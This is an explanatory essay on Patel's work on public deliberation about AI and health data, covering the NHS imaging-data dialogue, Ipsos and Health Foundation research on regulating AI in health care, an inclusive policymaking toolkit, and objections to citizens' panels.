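Ministers have sent mixed signals. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), and the government began considering how organisations could report AI incidents and near misses. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared losing access to the most advanced models and thought no country could pass such a law alone. The interviewees had wanted international rules partly because national ones would be hard to reconcile, and Reynolds used a similar point to argue against a national law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can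 still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

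## What does public deliberation add, and how did Patel want government to use it?

Some of the experts in *Debating Responsible AI* thought the public should help decide what responsible AI means. Patel's department at Ipsos had already asked the public a narrower question in the NHS AI Lab dialogue: who should decide whether AI researchers can use NHS patients' scans? The 47 participants' views shifted as they learned about the alternatives, and they often concluded that no single method was good enough.

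### Three ways of deciding

The workshops centred on an imaginary National Imaging Database. It would hold scans from hospitals across the UK, with names and other identifying details obscured, for training and testing AI. Ipsos and its partners, the Open Data Institute (ODI) and Imperial College Health Partners, described three ways of deciding who could use it and illustrated them with nine scenarios. These are three of the nine:

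- **Delegated decision-making.** Someone decides on patients' behalf. In one scenario, a committee of doctors, data scientists and legal and ethical experts reviews every application, together with a patient or member of the public.
- **Collective decision-making.** People decide as part of a group. In one scenario, a representative group of patients and the public draws up principles on who can use the data and for what. Doctors and other experts turn the principles into detailed rules and apply them to each request.
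- **Individual decision-making.** People decide for themselves or for someone they care for. In one scenario, the NHS asks every patient in advance how it may use their scans. A patient could agree to NHS research but refuse to let companies build products with the data.

Participants also learned about the National Data Opt-Out, which already lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning.

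### How people's views changed

Ipsos introduced delegated decisions first, and in most groups some people thought they were sufficient. These people assumed that the NHS already worked this way, trusted the specialists to know what they were doing and expected quick decisions. But most people preferred the expert committee to a scenario in which an organisation independent of the NHS was given the database. They suspected commercial motives and worried that the NHS would lose control of the data.

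After participants heard about collective decisions, the lack of public involvement in the delegated approach bothered them more. People who distrusted the government or the NHS were especially keen to open up the process. Most participants still wanted specialists involved, because they doubted that ordinary people could judge technical research or thought a persuasive research team might mislead them.

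Letting each patient decide offered the most choice, and some participants who had first favoured leaving decisions to experts ended up championing this approach. Others became more doubtful as they considered the practicalities. Contacting every patient would be expensive, and repeated requests for consent reminded people of website cookie notices. If many patients refused or never replied, the data would have gaps. Some participants, including people from ethnic minorities, already worried that minorities were underrepresented in the data used for AI, and feared that individual choice would make this worse. Five of the eight discussion groups wanted to include people's data unless they opted out, though some participants insisted on asking permission first.

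Not everyone moved towards wanting more control. One woman over 65 had always wanted a say but decided that having one would take time and delay research. Some people who had opted out of sharing their data planned to opt back in or were considering it.

Participants suggested combinations because each method made up for a weakness in another. Three examples were:

- The public sets the criteria for access, and specialists apply them.
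- Patients state their general preferences, and an expert committee decides on each request.
- A panel of patients and the public discusses each request, and specialists make the final decision.

All three give the public some influence without asking millions of patients to assess every project. Participants commonly thought that shaping the criteria or stating their preferences was more important than ruling on each application. Some wanted the method to depend on the research, with experts deciding alone in an emergency such as a pandemic and patients contributing more when a project concerned their own condition.

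In the last workshop, participants edited draft principles for each approach. Some removed the word "fast" from a principle about delegated decisions because they didn't want speed to make the decisions worse. Others asked for regular reviews of the criteria, with records that an auditor could check. Most groups removed a reference to paying members of the public who take part in collective decisions, but kept reimbursement of their expenses.

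### What the discussions added

The discussions showed that some people trust experts until they hear of another option. A survey can measure how many people trust experts, but it could not easily have shown this. The discussions also brought out people's reasons. When participants heard that an AI system for reviewing eye scans was 94% accurate, one young man found the figure very reassuring, but an older, short-sighted man worried about being in the other 6%.

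The shifts in opinion are harder to interpret. Ipsos varied the order of the scenarios between groups, but always introduced the delegated approach first, the collective second and the individual third. Participants may therefore have grown more interested in individual choice partly because it was newer to them, or because they had already heard the drawbacks of the other two approaches. They also became more willing to share data after talks by specialists, some of whom worked on health data. Without a comparison group that heard different talks, nobody can tell how much of that change came from better information and how much from persuasion.

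### Patel's link to the project

Patel's name does not appear in the report credited to Mackie and Weigold or in Ipsos' lists of the specialists who advised on the project. Any contribution Patel made as a senior member of the department is not on the public record.

Patel's former institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had a clearer influence. The project drew on the participation framework that Patel co-wrote and, for some of its more speculative scenarios, on the institute's work on assessing the effects of algorithms. It also consulted the institute's director. But the division into delegated, collective and individual decisions came from the ODI.

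The dialogue was meant to shape a research competition. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* still describes that competition as a future event, but carries a notice that the AI programme has ended. It does not report whether the competition took place or what came of it.

### Combining deliberation with a poll

A more recent study was more closely linked to a decision. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had set up an independent National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and the Health Foundation, a charity, was its research partner. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined the charity's annual polling with new deliberative research by Ipsos. Patel is not one of the paper's eight authors, but two of them, Rachel Burkitt and Kate Duxbury, work at Ipsos.

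In August and September 2025 the Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 members of the public and 2,000 NHS staff. *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports that 55% of the public thought technology improved the quality of care, though negative views had increased slightly over the year. A regulator can use figures like these to see whether support is rising or falling, but not to learn what would justify that support.

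Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* (2026) describes three workshops with 78 participants, held in March and April 2026 online and in person in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Accuracy was the participants' highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician working with enough time in a real-world setting. They also wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis, and continued monitoring after a tool came into use, but they accepted lighter rules for administrative tasks.

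The phrase "enough time" makes the standard demanding. A tool might outperform a rushed doctor but still do worse than the same doctor with an hour to spare. Rejecting such a tool could leave some patients worse off, so a regulator would have to decide which comparison to use. A poll that asked whether AI should be "accurate" would probably not have revealed this problem.

The participants put safety before speed, whereas those in 2022 wanted research to go ahead without delay. The two findings are compatible, because research on old scans is less likely to harm a patient directly than a faulty diagnosis is.

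The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026, according to ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative. Ipsos published its summary of the workshops the same day. The timing suggests that the research was planned as part of the Commission's work, but it doesn't show which recommendations the public changed.

### The argument Patel made to policymakers

Patel's fullest signed argument from the Ipsos years is the 2024 election article for the Academy of Social Sciences. It is about policymaking in general and does not discuss AI. Patel argued that bringing a cross-section of the public together with specialists and policymakers could make government more legitimate, transparent and accountable, which would lead to policies that work better and last longer.

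The article cites Ipsos projects on the cost of living, city economies, NHS waiting lists and net zero to support its case. The waiting-list project, in Coventry and Warwickshire, is the closest to AI. Participants broadly accepted using information about a patient's health to decide who should be treated first, but disagreed about using the social conditions that affect people's health. Anyone designing software to rank patients would need to know about that disagreement. Participants also wanted enough human involvement to limit bias.

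These examples are good evidence that people can discuss difficult trade-offs and explain what they consider fair. They are weaker evidence that public deliberation leads to better policies, because Patel doesn't describe a policy that deliberation changed or compare policies made with and without it.

For advice on how to do this well, Patel sent readers to Ipsos' *The Inclusive Policymaking Toolkit for Climate Action* (2023). The toolkit has no named author, so its wording can't be attributed to Patel. But Patel directed the Global Science Partnership, the government-funded climate project that produced it, and the signed recommendation shows that Patel endorsed its approach. The toolkit draws on pilots in Colombia, Kenya and the Seychelles and has six steps:

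1. **Define the policy question.** Policymakers identify a problem and divide it into smaller questions.
2. **Involve experts.** Scientists, civil society groups and industry help to refine the question. In the Seychelles, they replaced "climate proof" technologies with "climate smart" ones and added farming practices.
3. **Do focused research.** Researchers review the existing evidence before the public meets, and continue while the discussions are under way.
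4. **Involve citizens.** Between 20 and 150 people discuss the question, preferably over more than one session so that they have time to think.
5. **Make recommendations.** Researchers bring the evidence together, experts draft or approve the recommendations, and policymakers receive a briefing.
6. **Keep learning.** The people involved review what is working throughout the process, and not only at the end.

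The main advice, as in Ipsos MORI's earlier guide, is to involve the public early. Governments often consult the public on a draft, when officials have already ruled out most of the alternatives. People involved sooner may foresee practical problems that officials have missed. For AI, this would mean talking to benefit claimants before a department chooses an automated system, when it could still decide to automate a different task or none. NHS England used the same reasoning when it trialled a scheme in which AI developers would discuss risks with patients before getting access to medical images.

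The toolkit also recommends that policymakers usually choose participants who are directly affected by a policy, but use a representative sample when they want to test wider political acceptance. That distinction would matter for AI in welfare, because claimants know best how a wrong decision affects them, but other taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in cost and fraud.

Ipsos made a related case in *Citizens' juries and assemblies are welcome*, after Sue Gray, then an adviser to Keir Starmer, said that a Labour government would use citizens' juries. It credits Michelle Mackie, not Patel, but cites a 2018 Royal Society of Arts report that Patel co-wrote. In a survey for that report, 47% of respondents said they would have more trust in economic institutions that involved citizens in this way. The result is encouraging for Patel's case, but respondents were predicting their reaction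 to something most of them had probably never seen.

Connected by Data applied the argument to AI in its report on the People's Panel on AI, a deliberative review by members of the public in November 2023. It called for future AI summits to let similar groups observe the debates, question the participants and review the decisions.

### Objections to deliberation

Ipsos accepts that 47 or 78 people cannot speak for the country. One safeguard is to compare several exercises. The preference for giving specialists the final say, for example, also appeared in separate deliberations for the OneLondon and Discover-NOW health data programmes. Another safeguard is to test participants' recommendations in a larger survey. NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* planned to do this with a deliberative poll of 1,000 people.

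Surveys don't fully solve the problem. If participants support a policy after 12 hours of discussion and the wider public rejects it after reading two sentences, a minister has to decide which opinion should count for more. The participants know more about the policy, but everyone else has to live with it too. A sensible minister would look at why the two groups disagree and treat neither result as a public mandate.

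A deeper objection is about who controls the discussion. In the toolkit's process, policymakers choose the question and experts refine it before citizens join at the fourth step. People who don't want an AI system at all may therefore end up discussing how to run it. Mackie agrees that it is legitimate to criticise citizens' juries for their potential to entrench bureaucratic power. He recommends independent facilitators, an oversight group and a process that carries some "discomfort or jeopardy" for the policymaker.

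Outside evaluation can help too. The NHS dialogue had an evaluator, on a contract worth £20,400 according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website. But the evaluator was also working for a public body and joined after the Lab had set the project's aims. A better remedy would be to let participants change the question or reject all the options. This would be less convenient for the commissioning body, but it would make any support for a policy more convincing.

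Deliberation is also expensive. Paying the 47 participants in the NHS dialogue would have cost about £11,300 if everyone attended all four workshops, not including staff, recruitment and materials. NHS England set aside up to £2 million for the period to March 2025, mostly for large deliberations, according to its *National public engagement in the use of health and care data*.

Supporters reply that failed policies cost more. The *Citizens White Paper* gives the example of a £1.5 billion green homes grant scheme, which the government scrapped six months after its launch in 2020 because few people took it up. It argues that talking to the public first could have prevented the failure. That is plausible but hard to prove, and most decisions don't put £1.5 billion at risk. The cost is easiest to justify when a decision is expensive, hard to reverse or likely to divide people. Some participants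 in the NHS dialogue similarly wanted to reserve workshops on individual projects for complex or specialist research.

Finally, ministers can ignore the results, and the study of court records had little influence. NHS England's *Cohort 1* (2025), from a later deliberation on health data, carries a notice that its recommendations are not official government policy. Farmers in the Colombian pilot complained that such meetings often led to no concrete action.

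One good democratic reason not to make the recommendations binding is that voters can remove a minister but not a citizens' panel. Ipsos says the commissioning body should report back on what has changed, but this depends on goodwill. Ministers would keep the final say, but the safeguard would be stronger, if the commissioning body promised, before recruiting anyone, to respond to each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for those it rejected.

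### Patel's work after Ipsos

Patel's later work deals with AI more directly. According to Tech Policy Press, an online publication that lists Patel as a contributor, Patel now has a role in Public Voices in AI, a project on involving the public in AI. Patel is also a researcher at the Digital Good Network, a UK research programme on digital technology and society, and directs the Global Citizens' Assembly.

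The move was gradual, since Patel was already the network's policy engagement lead while at Ipsos in 2024. Running an assembly and a consultancy gives Patel more influence than at Ipsos over which questions the public discusses, though this work also needs funders, and governments can still ignore the answers.
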